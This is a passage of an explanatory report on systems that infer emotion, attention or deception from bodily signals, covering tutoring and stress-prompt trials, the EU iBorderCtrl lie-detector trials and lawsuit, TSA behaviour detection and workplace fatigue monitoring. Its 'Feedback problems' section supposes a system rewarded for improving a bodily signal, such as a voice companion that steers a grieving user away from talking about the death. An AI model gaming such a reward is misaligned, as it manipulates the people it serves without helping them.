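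A later version also responded to disengagement, with short tips, progress charts or easier questions. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014, *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*) tested it on 67 students. The table shows the average learning gain, which is a student's improvement as a percentage of the most they could have improved. Numbers of students are in parentheses.

| | Responds to disengagement and uncertainty | Responds to disengagement only | Responds to neither |
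|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 53.2 (23) | 51.4 (22) | 46.6 (22) |
| Men | 58.8 (7) | 62.2 (10) | 38.7 (11) |
| Women | 47.5 (16) | 40.6 (12) | 54.6 (11) |

The overall differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.62). Responding to disengagement alone produced a significant benefit among men, while the differences among women were not significant. Litman and Forbes-Riley had predicted that the effect would vary by gender. But in their earlier work, where a hidden human operator did the detection, responding to uncertainty had helped only women. Men and women may benefit from different kinds of adaptation, or the small groups may have produced unstable results. This trial had no group that received the same help at random.

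D'Mello and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Burleson and Picard tested whether responding to bodily signals matters. While 61 children worked on a puzzle, an on-screen companion either mirrored their expressions, posture and arousal (its skin turned redder to show arousal) or followed a recording based on average participants. Responding to the children's own signals made no significant overall difference to their frustration, persistence or bond with the companion, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

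The best evidence that timing matters comes from a system that detects lapses of attention instead of emotions. In *Eye-Mind reader*, Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020) tracked people's eyes as they read a deliberately mundane text about soap bubbles. When a classifier inferred that a reader's mind was wandering, the program asked the reader to explain the concept on the page. If the explanation was poor, the reader had to reread part of the text and improve the explanation. Each reader was matched with someone in a control group, who received the same interruptions whether or not their own mind was wandering.

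The groups did equally well immediately after reading. A week later, readers whose interruptions depended on their own attention did better than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations on factual questions and 0.31 on questions requiring inference. If scores are normally distributed, an advantage of 0.35 means that a random member of the first group would outscore a random member of the control group about 60 percent of the time. Extra questions alone cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups received them. But an earlier system from the same laboratory, which used multiple-choice questions, had produced no overall benefit. The comparison also does not show whether simple breaks from reading would have worked as well. Eye movements are part of reading, so they are probably a better guide to a reader's attention than a pulse is to a student's frustration.

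People can benefit from false information about their bodies. D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment in which learners heard a fast or a resting heartbeat and were told it was their own. On difficult questions, they learned more than people who heard nothing, and the speed of the heartbeat made no difference. A system can therefore seem to work because people believe it is monitoring them, even if its readings are wrong.

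### Trials of stress prompts

The protocol *Sense2Stop* describes a trial of stress prompts for smokers who are trying to quit. Wearable sensors send data to a phone, where an algorithm called cStress classifies each minute as probably stressed or probably not. A random draw then determines whether the phone suggests a stress management exercise. The trial is micro-randomised, meaning that each person is randomised many times, so researchers can compare what happens after a prompt with what happens without one.

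*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) explains that each smoker should receive an average of 1.5 prompts a day while classified as stressed and 1.5 at other times. Researchers can then test whether prompts help and whether they help more when the detector infers stress. The design suits this question but needs good sensor data. In *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, only 45 of the 75 enrolled smokers had enough data for an analysis of the days before they tried to quit.

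A smaller smoking trial, reported in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), used the same algorithm, cStress. The team planned to send mindfulness exercises and motivational messages at moments of high and low negative emotion. But cStress, which they describe as too stringent, hardly ever detected high negative emotion. Participants completed only six questionnaires after such detections, and the team left these out of the analysis.

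The main results therefore come from prompts at other moments, in the 16 of 38 participants who wore the sensors and used the exercises enough. In the final week, negative emotion averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt and 2.07 without one. This was the only significant result among 27 comparisons (nine outcomes in three periods). If prompts had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the team's significance threshold would be about one in three. Even if the effect is real, it is not evidence that detecting stress helped.

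The detector in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) worked more often. The researchers first spent a day measuring how each person's heart rate variability (RMSSD) changed with movement. Over the next three days, the system sent a prompt when RMSSD was well below the level predicted from movement in 13 of the previous 28 minutes. It also sent prompts at random times. In the first trial, 60 people responded to every prompt with a minute of slow breathing. In the second, 50 people either paid attention to their breathing or focused on an object.

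People felt slightly less stressed after the exercises, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.07 in the second. Stress did not differ significantly between triggered and random prompts. The first trial could have missed a difference because only 20 people in it received any triggered prompts, but 44 did in the second. Neither trial included prompts without an exercise, so it is unclear how much the exercises themselves reduced stress.

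The heart signal did rise more after triggered exercises than after random ones. Over the ten minutes after the exercise, the increase in RMSSD from its level before the prompt was about 13 percent greater in the first trial and about 9 percent greater in the second. Some of this was probably natural recovery, because triggered prompts came when RMSSD was unusually low. The team found a smaller rise after moments that met the trigger rule but led to no prompt, which supports a real effect on the heart. However, these moments were not a random sample, because some fell within the hour after an earlier prompt, when the system stayed silent.

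Short-term relief may also not last. Neupane and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which a chatbot offered 86 people exercises, sometimes because email, calendar, camera and heart rate data suggested stress. Average stress fell from 2.16 to 1.82 on a five-point scale after an exercise, but did not fall significantly over the whole trial. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes a newer trial, which enrolled 213 people to compare personalised, well-timed exercises with general advice on stress. As in the AutoTutor trial, only one group receives the extra support, so a benefit would not show that the timing was responsible.

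### Feedback problems

The trials by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues show that a system's action can change the signal it reads. Slow breathing directly affects heart rate variability, so RMSSD rose during the exercise whether or not the prompt had come at a stressful moment. A watch that used RMSSD to measure the exercise's success would record a success even if the wearer felt no better.

A system that learns from such readings could overestimate how well its prompts work. Suppose a watch sends 100 prompts and counts each as a success if the wearer's pulse returns to normal within ten minutes. If 50 of the prompts are false alarms caused by a brief rise in pulse, such as from climbing stairs, and the pulse would have returned to normal anyway, the watch will still record at least 50 successes and might send more prompts as a result. This risk is hypothetical, since the systems in these trials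 did not use the wearer's later pulse to decide how often to intervene.

Users may also learn to produce the response that the system rewards. This is the point of the game Nevermind, which gets easier when players calm themselves. It is less welcome in education. Mills and colleagues report that some readers in their earlier experiment skimmed the text for answers when the program made them reread it, which shows that people adapt to a system's tests. A bored student might similarly learn to stare at the screen, and an anxious caller to speak calmly, but the trials did not measure whether people learned to manipulate the sensors.

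The most serious concern is that a system rewarded for improving a bodily signal will do so without helping the person. There is good evidence that a signal can improve without a matching improvement in how the person feels. In the trials by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues, a program designed only to raise RMSSD would have favoured triggered prompts, although the participants' stress ratings gave no reason to prefer them.

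Unpleasant states such as confusion can also be useful. D'Mello and colleagues describe two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, in which on-screen characters contradicted each other about the design of scientific studies. When the contradictions confused the learners, they did substantially better on later tests, while contradictions that did not confuse them had no effect. The learners who became confused may have been paying more attention in the first place. Still, a tutoring system rewarded for reducing confusion might remove the problems that make students think.

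Errors in the signal matter more when a system chooses among many options. Suppose a program generates many images and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction score from an EEG classifier. If the score is the sum of true satisfaction and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, the winner is still likely to be better than a typical image, but on average by only half as much as its score suggests. The result could be worse if the program found a kind of image, such as a startling one, that raised the score without pleasing anyone.

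By the same reasoning, a voice companion rewarded for making users sound calmer could learn to steer a grieving person away from talking about the death. No trial described here shows this, because none let a system choose its own strategy for improving a bodily signal.

### Asking, correcting and undoing

When an inference is uncertain, the system can ask the user before acting. Suppose the annoyance of being asked reduces the benefit by *C*, the user answers accurately, and the system acts only if the answer is yes. The average result is then *pG* − *C*, so asking is better than doing nothing if *p* > *C*/*G*, and better than acting without asking if *p* < 1 − *C*/*L*.

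With the earlier values of *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, and *C* = 0.1, asking is the best option whenever *p* is between 0.10 and 0.97. For the tutor that is right half the time, asking gains 0.4 on average, while interrupting with encouragement immediately loses 1. In course slides, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, summarises the three options as act, ask and wait, and attributes the two thresholds between them to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz.

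Neupane and colleagues tested a watch app that detected possible stress responses, waited for each one to end, and then asked the wearer whether they had been stressed and, if so, what had caused it. Over 14 weeks, 122 people gave more than 26,000 ratings and received weekly charts of their answers. Their average rating in the first week was 1.72 on a scale where 1 meant "probably not stressed" and 2 meant "unsure". This average does not measure the detector's accuracy, because the app deliberately included some low-scoring moments. But an app that had assumed stress at every prompt would often have been wrong.

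The ratings fell by about 11 percent over the study, and some participants said they had started taking breaks or planning their days better. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the app contributed. Stress might have fallen anyway, or participants might have changed how they used the scale. The decline remained after the team excluded the first week, when people often report more negative feelings than they do later, but this does not rule out a slower change in how participants answered.

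An app can also rely on people's own reports instead of a sensor. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes MARS, a smoking trial in which a phone app prompted people up to six times a day to report whether they were feeling bad and whether cigarettes were available. The app then randomised whether to offer support. Self-reports measure a feeling more directly than a pulse does, but the app has to interrupt people to collect them.

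People do not always answer prompts, and participants in the study by Neupane and colleagues responded to 74 percent of theirs. Waiting until a stressful event was over made it easier to answer, but the app then could not help during the event. Answering may also be difficult for the people Zhang and colleagues hope to help. A drowsy driver may not notice being drowsy, so an alarm should sound without asking. If preventing a crash is worth 100 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary beep, the alarm should sound when the chance that it will prevent a crash exceeds about 1 percent. This assumes that false alarms do not lead drivers to switch the system off.

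When users correct an inference, they give the system labels that can help to personalise it. The app that Neupane and colleagues tested let people edit their earlier ratings and descriptions, but it also showed them its estimate of how likely each event was to be stressful, which may have influenced their answers. The false heartbeat experiment suggests that people can take such information seriously even when it is wrong. Asking users for their rating before showing them the estimate would make their answers more independent.

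A system that neither asks nor accepts corrections can still reduce *L* by taking only actions that are easy to undo. A student can ignore an unnecessary hint, and a game can restore its difficulty after a minute. Moving the student to an easier course on the same evidence would be much harder to reverse. Storing the inference would be too, because months later a teacher might read a note that the student was "disengaged" and have no way to check it.

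## What border and airport trials have shown

From September 2016 to August 2019, the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at its land borders. It included an automated lie detector, which border police in Hungary, Latvia and Greece tested on real travellers who volunteered. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* puts the budget at 4.5 million euros, all from the EU, and lists 13 partners, including police forces, universities and technology companies.

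The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before the journey, a traveller uploaded a picture of their passport to a website and answered questions from an animated man in uniform while a webcam recorded their face. The website then issued a code. At the border, a guard scanned the code, took fingerprints, compared the traveller's face with the passport, and saw a score out of 100 for truthfulness. The system rated travellers as medium or high risk according to how many of their answers it judged false.

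The trials lasted nine months, according to *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019). They took place on Hungary's border with Serbia, Latvia's with Russia and Greece's with North Macedonia. The project designed its portable equipment for roads, footpaths and railway stations, although some early news stories, such as *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018), mentioned airports.

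### How iBorderCtrl scored a face

The lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, a system that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had patented. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works:

1. Neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of video.
2. Other networks classify what they find, for example whether the left eye is closed or half closed.
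3. The software summarises one second of these changes as 38 numbers, which describe the eyes, the face, the angle of the face and some other features.
4. A final network converts the 38 numbers into a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive).

The score for an answer is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The initial version classed an answer as deceptive if *D* was at least 0.05, truthful if it was at most −0.05, and unknown in between. Suppose a traveller's answer about their suitcase produces scores of 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and 0. The average is 0.1, so the answer is classed as deceptive. If the third score had been −0.9, the average would have been −0.025 and the result "unknown". A second of video is usable only if it shows the face and both eyes, but there is no minimum number of usable seconds, so a single second could decide the result.

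The developers assumed that liars experience stress, mental effort, a need to control their behaviour, or pleasure at fooling someone, and that these states affect the face. They let the network learn which combinations of movements mattered. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, object that the webcam recorded only 30 frames a second, while researchers typically use 200 to capture microexpressions, which can last as little as a twenty-fifth of a second. O'Shea and colleagues say they instead measured "microgestures", such as an eye going from open to half open. The objection is weaker if the network relied on slower movements, but O'Shea and colleagues did not report which movements it used.

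### The developers' accuracy test

The published test involved 32 volunteers. They all packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?", from a still picture of a border guard with a synthetic voice. The 15 truthful volunteers used their own identities. The 17 deceptive ones learned a false identity and a short life story, and an assistant hid one of three kinds of prohibited item in a perfume box in their luggage: a fake infectious sample, soap powder standing in for drugs, or an agricultural product such as seeds.

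The network classified about 97 percent of the data correctly when it was trained and tested on the same people. The 86,586 one-second windows would add up to 45 minutes per person if they did not overlap, which is implausibly long for 13 short answers. Neighbouring windows therefore probably shared many frames, and some of the same frames probably appeared in both the training and test data, which would have inflated the accuracy.

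In a better test, the team trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs:

| Pair | Truthful person | Correct | Deceptive person | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
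| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |
| Average | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

The "75 percent accuracy" in press reports comes from these averages. Each figure in them is the share of one person's material that the network classified correctly, not the share of people it classified correctly. The material was probably answers, with the "unknown" ones left out, since 13 answers cannot otherwise give exactly 50 percent. If a border system had classified each person by the majority of their answers, it would have caught seven of the nine liars and cleared six of the nine truthful people, with two ties. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of liars caught runs from 40 to 97 percent.

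The network probably did better than guessing. It averaged 74.6 percent across the nine pairs, which would be unlikely by chance (*p* is about 0.004 in a simple t-test). So it had learned some difference between the two groups, but that difference may not have been lying. Only the deceptive volunteers had to recall a biography they had just learned. A network that detected the effort of remembering would do well in this experiment but miss a smuggler travelling under their own name.

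The network may also have used gender, which was one of its 38 inputs according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. Seven of the 10 women in the experiment lied, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so a network could improve its score by classifying women as liars more often. The results are consistent with this. On average, the network correctly classified lying women 87 percent of the time and lying men 57 percent of the time, and its worst result for a truthful person was for the only truthful woman it was tested on. The sample is far too small to prove a bias, but these results were a good reason to check for one before the border trials. O’Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have affected the results and that they needed more data.

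### Applying the result to 100,000 travellers

Suppose the two averages did apply to whole travellers, and 100 of 100,000 travellers lie. The predictive-value formula then gives:

| | Lying | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 74 | 24,426 |
| Cleared | 26 | 75,474 |

Only 0.3 percent of the flagged travellers are lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate the same percentage, and find that about one traveller in four would have to be lying for half of the flags to be correct.

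Supporters could reply that a flag only leads to a closer check. According to Lawfare, low-risk travellers would face minimal checks so that guards could concentrate on the rest. That aim is reasonable, and the test would help if it were really this accurate. Checking the 24,500 flagged travellers would catch up to 74 liars, compared with about 25 if the same number were chosen at random. But the other 26 liars would pass through with lighter checks than before, and a quarter of honest travellers would face extra ones. The case for the system therefore depends on an accuracy estimate from 18 test results in a staged experiment.

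### What outsiders found

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four answers as lies and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian officer told her the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned her detailed results only by filing a request under European privacy law.

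One false alarm isn't enough to estimate the error rate, but this one is what we would expect from the developers' own figures. If the detector misjudges 24.45 percent of honest answers, it would flag about four of an honest traveller's 16 answers as lies. If the errors were independent, only about 1 percent of honest travellers would have no answers flagged. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain people, as they did in the developers' test, so more travellers would have no answers flagged and some would have many.

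The border trials could have produced a better estimate, but apparently did not. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, sued for access to documents from the iBorderCtrl project. His dossier, *iBorderCtrl*, reports that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted the project had not evaluated how many people the detector classified as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more errors with some groups. Measuring the error rate would have required knowing which travellers had lied, which is much harder at a border than in a laboratory.

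Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept that there was no evidence that monitoring tiny facial movements is an accurate way to detect lies. Minkin and Brandner (2024) argue in *Borderline decisions?* that a detector based on a disputed theory could still be worth using if it were accurate enough, but that this one was not. They compare its 75 percent accuracy with the 76.7 percent that trained parole officers achieved in another study. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show whether the detector is more accurate than border guards, and nobody has shown that it is.

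### The project's defence

The project's defenders mainly argued that it was only research. On the project's website, the team acknowledged that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but said that the trials were voluntary and that "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur". Consent makes a trial much less objectionable, but a volunteer can still get a worse result because of their sex or ethnicity.

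The European Commission said in 2019 that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed its scientific assumptions, including the statistical significance of the lie detector. According to Patrick Breyer, the EU has refused to release that assessment. The project's final summary described the results of some components as "very interesting and promising". Gizmodo's *An AI Lie Detector Is Going to Start Questioning Travelers* reported that the project's coordinator, George Boultadakis, said the system would help border agents make more accurate and efficient checks. A human guard would still make the final decision.

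The Commission also said that it had not expected ready-made products, but AlgorithmWatch obtained a project document stating that industry was developing iBorderCtrl mainly to "one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". In its communications plan, the project acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would require new legislation, and proposed promoting such reforms to politicians and border authorities. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that the EU had blacked out this passage but someone made it legible again.

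### The lawsuit over the project's documents

Breyer asked for the project's documents in November 2018. The EU's research agency released one in full and another in part, and withheld the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. He sued in March 2019.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, partly upheld his claim on 15 December 2021 (case T-158/19). According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, it did so because the agency had ignored his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had withheld passages on general questions that would have arisen whatever technology the companies built. But the General Court allowed the agency to keep secret its assessments of the specific technology, including its legal and ethical implications. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* welcomed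 the ruling's recognition of a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology, although the judges did not think that interest outweighed the commercial ones in this case. They also ordered Breyer to pay some of the agency's costs, because he had obtained an unredacted document himself and published it before the case was over.

Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (case C-135/22 P), though it found errors in the lower court's reasoning. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, describes two. First, the General Court had argued that EU institutions and governments could request information about the results, but they would have to keep it confidential, so their access would not inform the public. Second, it had relied on the participants' legal duty to respect fundamental rights, but having that duty does not show that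 they complied with it. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had offered both arguments only as additional support.

The campaign group ARTICLE 19 criticised the judgment but drew three useful principles from it: only the "tools and technologies" developed in a research project can be trade secrets, the project's results are not automatically secret, and the public may be entitled to information before the project ends.

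Breyer received many more documents after the first judgment, often heavily redacted. He says the material still secret includes the assessment of false positives and false negatives, the risk of stigmatising certain groups, and the technical requirements of the lie detector. According to Biometric Update's *Partial success in transparency lawsuit into EU’s AI lie detector research*, participants must publish a scientific report within four years. Yet more than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the documents describing the results of the border trials.

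### Sensor trials in the United States and Britain

The United States tested similar ideas earlier. Its three best-known programmes differed in whether a machine or a person observed the traveller:

| Programme | Observer | What it observed |
|---|---|---|
| AVATAR | Sensors in an interview kiosk | Voice, eyes and other behaviour |
| FAST | Remote sensors | Heartbeat, breathing, eyes, skin temperature and movement |
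| TSA behaviour detection | Trained officers | Appearance and behaviour |

AVATAR, short for Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time, is a kiosk in which an animated officer interviews the traveller. Researchers at the University of Arizona led its development. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the researchers tested it at the southern US border and tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries in 2012. Little is known about the outcome of either trial.

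Laboratory evidence is easier to find. In one series of experiments, volunteers tried to smuggle a fake bomb past an animated interviewer. The researchers tried to make such experiments realistic by offering substantial bonuses and having volunteers carry out the staged crime themselves. They also deliberately raised the volunteers' anxiety. In *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection*, Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues used a concealed information test with an animated interviewer after a mock crime. Electrodermal activity confirmed that the interviews caused arousal, but this is not evidence that the system can detect lies.

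Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) was a Department of Homeland Security project to detect "malintent", meaning a plan to cause harm. It measured people from a distance as they answered questions. In 2011 *Nature* reported that the department had completed a first field test at an undisclosed site that was not an airport, and that it claimed about 70 percent accuracy in the laboratory. The people with "malintent" were volunteers whom the researchers had told to cause a disruption.

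The UK Border Agency ran its own trial in 2011, using facial and thermal cameras to look for stress, anxiety and deception at an immigration desk. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found little information about its results either.

### The TSA's behaviour detection officers

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a far larger programme, called SPOT, that used people instead of sensors. Officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear and deception. Each sign was worth a number of points, and passengers with enough points received extra screening or were approached by police. Like automated systems, the officers inferred hidden intentions from outward signs.

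The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2013 that the TSA had spent about 900 million dollars on the programme since 2007. The GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found people who judge deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. The rate at which officers referred passengers for extra screening varied significantly between airports, and 21 of the 25 officers the GAO interviewed said some of the signs were subjective. The GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the signs could identify dangerous passengers.

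The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing mainly a 2011 study in which the programme identified high-risk travellers about nine times as often as random screening did. Random screening was the right comparison because it showed what the officers added. But the GAO found that the study relied on unreliable data and had other weaknesses that prevented it from showing whether the programme worked.

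The TSA later revised its list to 36 signs, and the GAO examined the evidence for them in July 2017. The TSA had cited 178 sources, of which 175 did not provide valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Many were news articles and opinion pieces. The TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. By then, it had ended the specialist role of behaviour detection officer and moved the officers into ordinary screening work, where they could still use the signs.

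Critics also cite missed suspects. *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues* (2017) reports that TSA officers failed to identify at least 16 travellers who were later linked to terrorism. This is weaker evidence than the audits because it is unclear whether an officer observed each traveller or whether the travellers were planning anything on the day they flew.

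### Border use since the trials

The best-documented successor to iBorderCtrl is TRESSPASS, another EU research project, which received 8 million euros. One of its components analysed smiles, blinks, hand movements and posture in recorded interviews, on the hypothesis that these could indicate insincerity or nervousness. TRESSPASS's *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* covers tests of the wider system at three border crossings. Other projects took up different parts of iBorderCtrl. FLEXI-cross, for example, planned to draw on iBorderCtrl's portable equipment and its methods for reducing the time spent on each traveller.

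These were research trials and do not show that any EU country uses a lie detector in routine border checks. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) describes AVATAR and iBorderCtrl as pilots. Minkin and Brandner wrote in 2024 that it was not known whether iBorderCtrl would ever enter service, and AlgorithmWatch's later account names no border where it has done so. The use of commercial products is harder to track. In 2022, border screening was among the reported uses of the eye-tracking test EyeDetect, but the company's customer numbers do not show which authorities used it or what they did with the results.

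The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, is sometimes confused with these projects. It records non-EU travellers' passport details, fingerprints, facial images, and the dates and places of their crossings. It uses facial images to confirm identity, which requires no inference about honesty or emotion. The confusion is understandable because the iBorderCtrl consortium wrote in a progress report that its system already had many of the features planned for the Entry/Exit System. The two systems share features such as biometric identification, but this is no evidence that they shared the lie detector.

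AlgorithmWatch also suggests that lawmakers left border uses out of the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition so that systems like iBorderCtrl could be deployed. This is speculation about their motives, and the omission does not show that any such system has been deployed.

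## What workplace deployments have shown

An employer can monitor the same people every day for years and often learns the outcomes, such as which of a haulage company's drivers crashed or which of a call centre's customers complained. Workplaces could therefore produce much better evidence than the border trials did, but employers and vendors have so far published little. One of the most detailed accounts of a workplace system comes from a regulator that fined the bank using it.

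| System | What it infers | What the employer does with the result | Main sources of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue cameras in vehicles | Drowsiness, distraction | Sounds an alarm, sometimes also contacts the driver | Vendors, some researchers |
| Caps that record EEG | Fatigue, emotion | Changes the worker's tasks or breaks | Employers, through journalists |
| Wristbands and sensor clothing | Physical strain, fatigue, stress | Warns the worker or a supervisor | Researchers |
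| Voice analysis in call centres | Anger, dissatisfaction, tiredness | Calls customers back, prompts or rates staff | A regulator, journalists |
| Automated video interviews | Suitability for a job | Ranks applicants | Vendors, complainants |

One device can serve several purposes. A mining company might use a camera only to wake a driver who nods off, or it might also cut the driver's bonus based on the number of alarms.

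### Patents and products

Patent applications make employers' use of emotion tracking look more extensive than it is. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times column, lists recent filings by Microsoft on recording expressions and body language in meetings, by Amazon on tracking emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia on inferring them from audio. In August 2026, 404 Media reported that Meta had patented a wearable device that analyses the wearer's emotions from recordings of their voice and surroundings. According to The Daily Upside's *Snap patent brings emotion detection to workplace surveillance*, a Snap application describes entering inferred states such as stress, anger and "disrespect" in an employee's record, where they could inform layoffs and promotions.

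In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied what such proposals would mean for workers and warned that the technology's failures can be invisible and still influence important decisions. But The Irish Times points out that most patents never become products. The office-rental company WeWork developed a working prototype to track moods in its co-working spaces, but the idea was never widely adopted. The prototype gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles.

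Other products are on sale or on trial. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises an investigation by the journalist Ellen Cushing. MorphCast labels people's expressions in video meetings, Imentiv offers to analyse job applicants' emotions, and the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs that measure heart rate, breathing rate and "nervousness". Cushing tried MorphCast in a meeting with a manager, and it returned mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested". Her test shows that the product produces labels, but not that they are accurate.

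Nobody seems to have a good count of how many employers use these products. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues) cites an estimate that the emotion AI market was worth about $23 billion in 2022. Cushing's article gives an estimate that the market will triple to $9 billion by 2030, which implies about $3 billion now. The two estimates almost certainly cover different markets. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) mentions an industry forecast that half of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. The consulting firm Gartner says that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that includes logging keystrokes and taking screenshots.

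### Fatigue alarms

Fatigue monitoring has the best case for a real benefit because the danger is immediate, a driver can act on the warning within seconds, and prolonged eye closure is a fairly direct sign of fatigue.

*Optix and Smart Eye launch its fleet fatigue system* (Salivio, 2026) describes a product announced in November 2026. A camera in the cab monitors the driver for signs of drowsiness, distraction and impairment, and a team at Optix responds to critical events in real time, whereas many existing products only sound an alarm. The companies say that fatigue contributes to up to 20 percent of road crashes, but this figure doesn't measure the product's effect. Even if a system prevented half of all fatigue-related crashes, total crashes would fall by at most 10 percent.

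The human response may matter a good deal. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues tested this in commercial trucks (*The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*, 2017). Compared with silent monitoring, alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by about 66 percent, and alarms combined with real-time feedback to the employer reduced them by about 95 percent.

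These are large effects in real working conditions, but the study counted fatigue events detected by the monitoring system, not crashes. One member of the team also worked for Seeing Machines, which made the equipment. Some drivers may have rested more, while others may have learned to avoid movements that set off the alarm. A count of detected events cannot fully separate these explanations, though at least some of the improvement is very likely real.

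These cameras are also becoming common outside fleets. Mitchell (2026), in *Seeing Machines wins mirror-based monitoring deal in Europe*, reports that EU vehicle safety requirements for driver monitoring were taking effect in July 2026. Seeing Machines' new system, built into a rear-view mirror, should enter production in 2028. Drivers of private cars have no employer who might want the recordings.

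#### Caps that read brain activity

EEG could in principle detect drowsiness before the eyes close. The best-known reports of its use at work come from China. In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that companies there had put EEG sensors in workers' caps and helmets to look for fatigue and emotions such as anxiety. Managers reportedly used the readings to adjust the pace of work and timing of breaks. An official at State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power credited the programme with raising profits by about 2 billion yuan since 2014.

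That figure comes from the employer and is weak evidence. Many other things affect a power company's profits over four years, and the report described no comparison group. EEG recorded from a moving worker is noisy, so a claim to detect specific emotions from it needs much stronger support than a claim to detect sleepiness.

Newer projects focus on fatigue. Guthrie (2026) reports in *O'Shaughnessy Ventures backs engineer using brain data to fight driver fatigue* that one project, aimed at truck drivers, has received funding. It is still in development, so it has no record yet of preventing crashes.

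### Wearables and accidents

The broadest recent evidence on workplace wearables is a systematic review published in May 2026. Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues, in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, searched two research databases, found 742 records and narrowed them to 60 studies. The devices included motion sensors, physiological sensors, protective equipment with built-in electronics, and exoskeletons, which support the body during heavy work.

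Many of the studies reported high accuracy in detecting awkward postures, fatigue, heat strain and falls. Some exoskeletons and garments reduced muscle activity, perceived tiredness or heat load, though results varied and some exoskeletons may affect balance. Real-time feedback improved performance on safety-related tasks, mostly in experiments. But the review found little consistent evidence that these technologies led to a lasting reduction in accidents. Most evaluations were short or took place under controlled conditions, and the studies differed too much for a meta-analysis.

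The finding about hazard detection also covers devices that do not infer what a worker feels, such as helmets that detect toxic gas and belts that detect bending. High accuracy in detecting falls is therefore not evidence that a wristband can recognise stress. Mendes and colleagues also rated a substantial proportion of the studies as high quality, but a short laboratory study that did not count accidents could meet all seven of their criteria, which included clear objectives, relevance and a discussion of limitations.

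It is easy to see why small studies can't settle the question of accidents. Suppose 2 percent of workers are injured each year, and a device would reduce this to 1.5 percent. The number of workers needed in each half of a randomised trial is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.015. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The result is:

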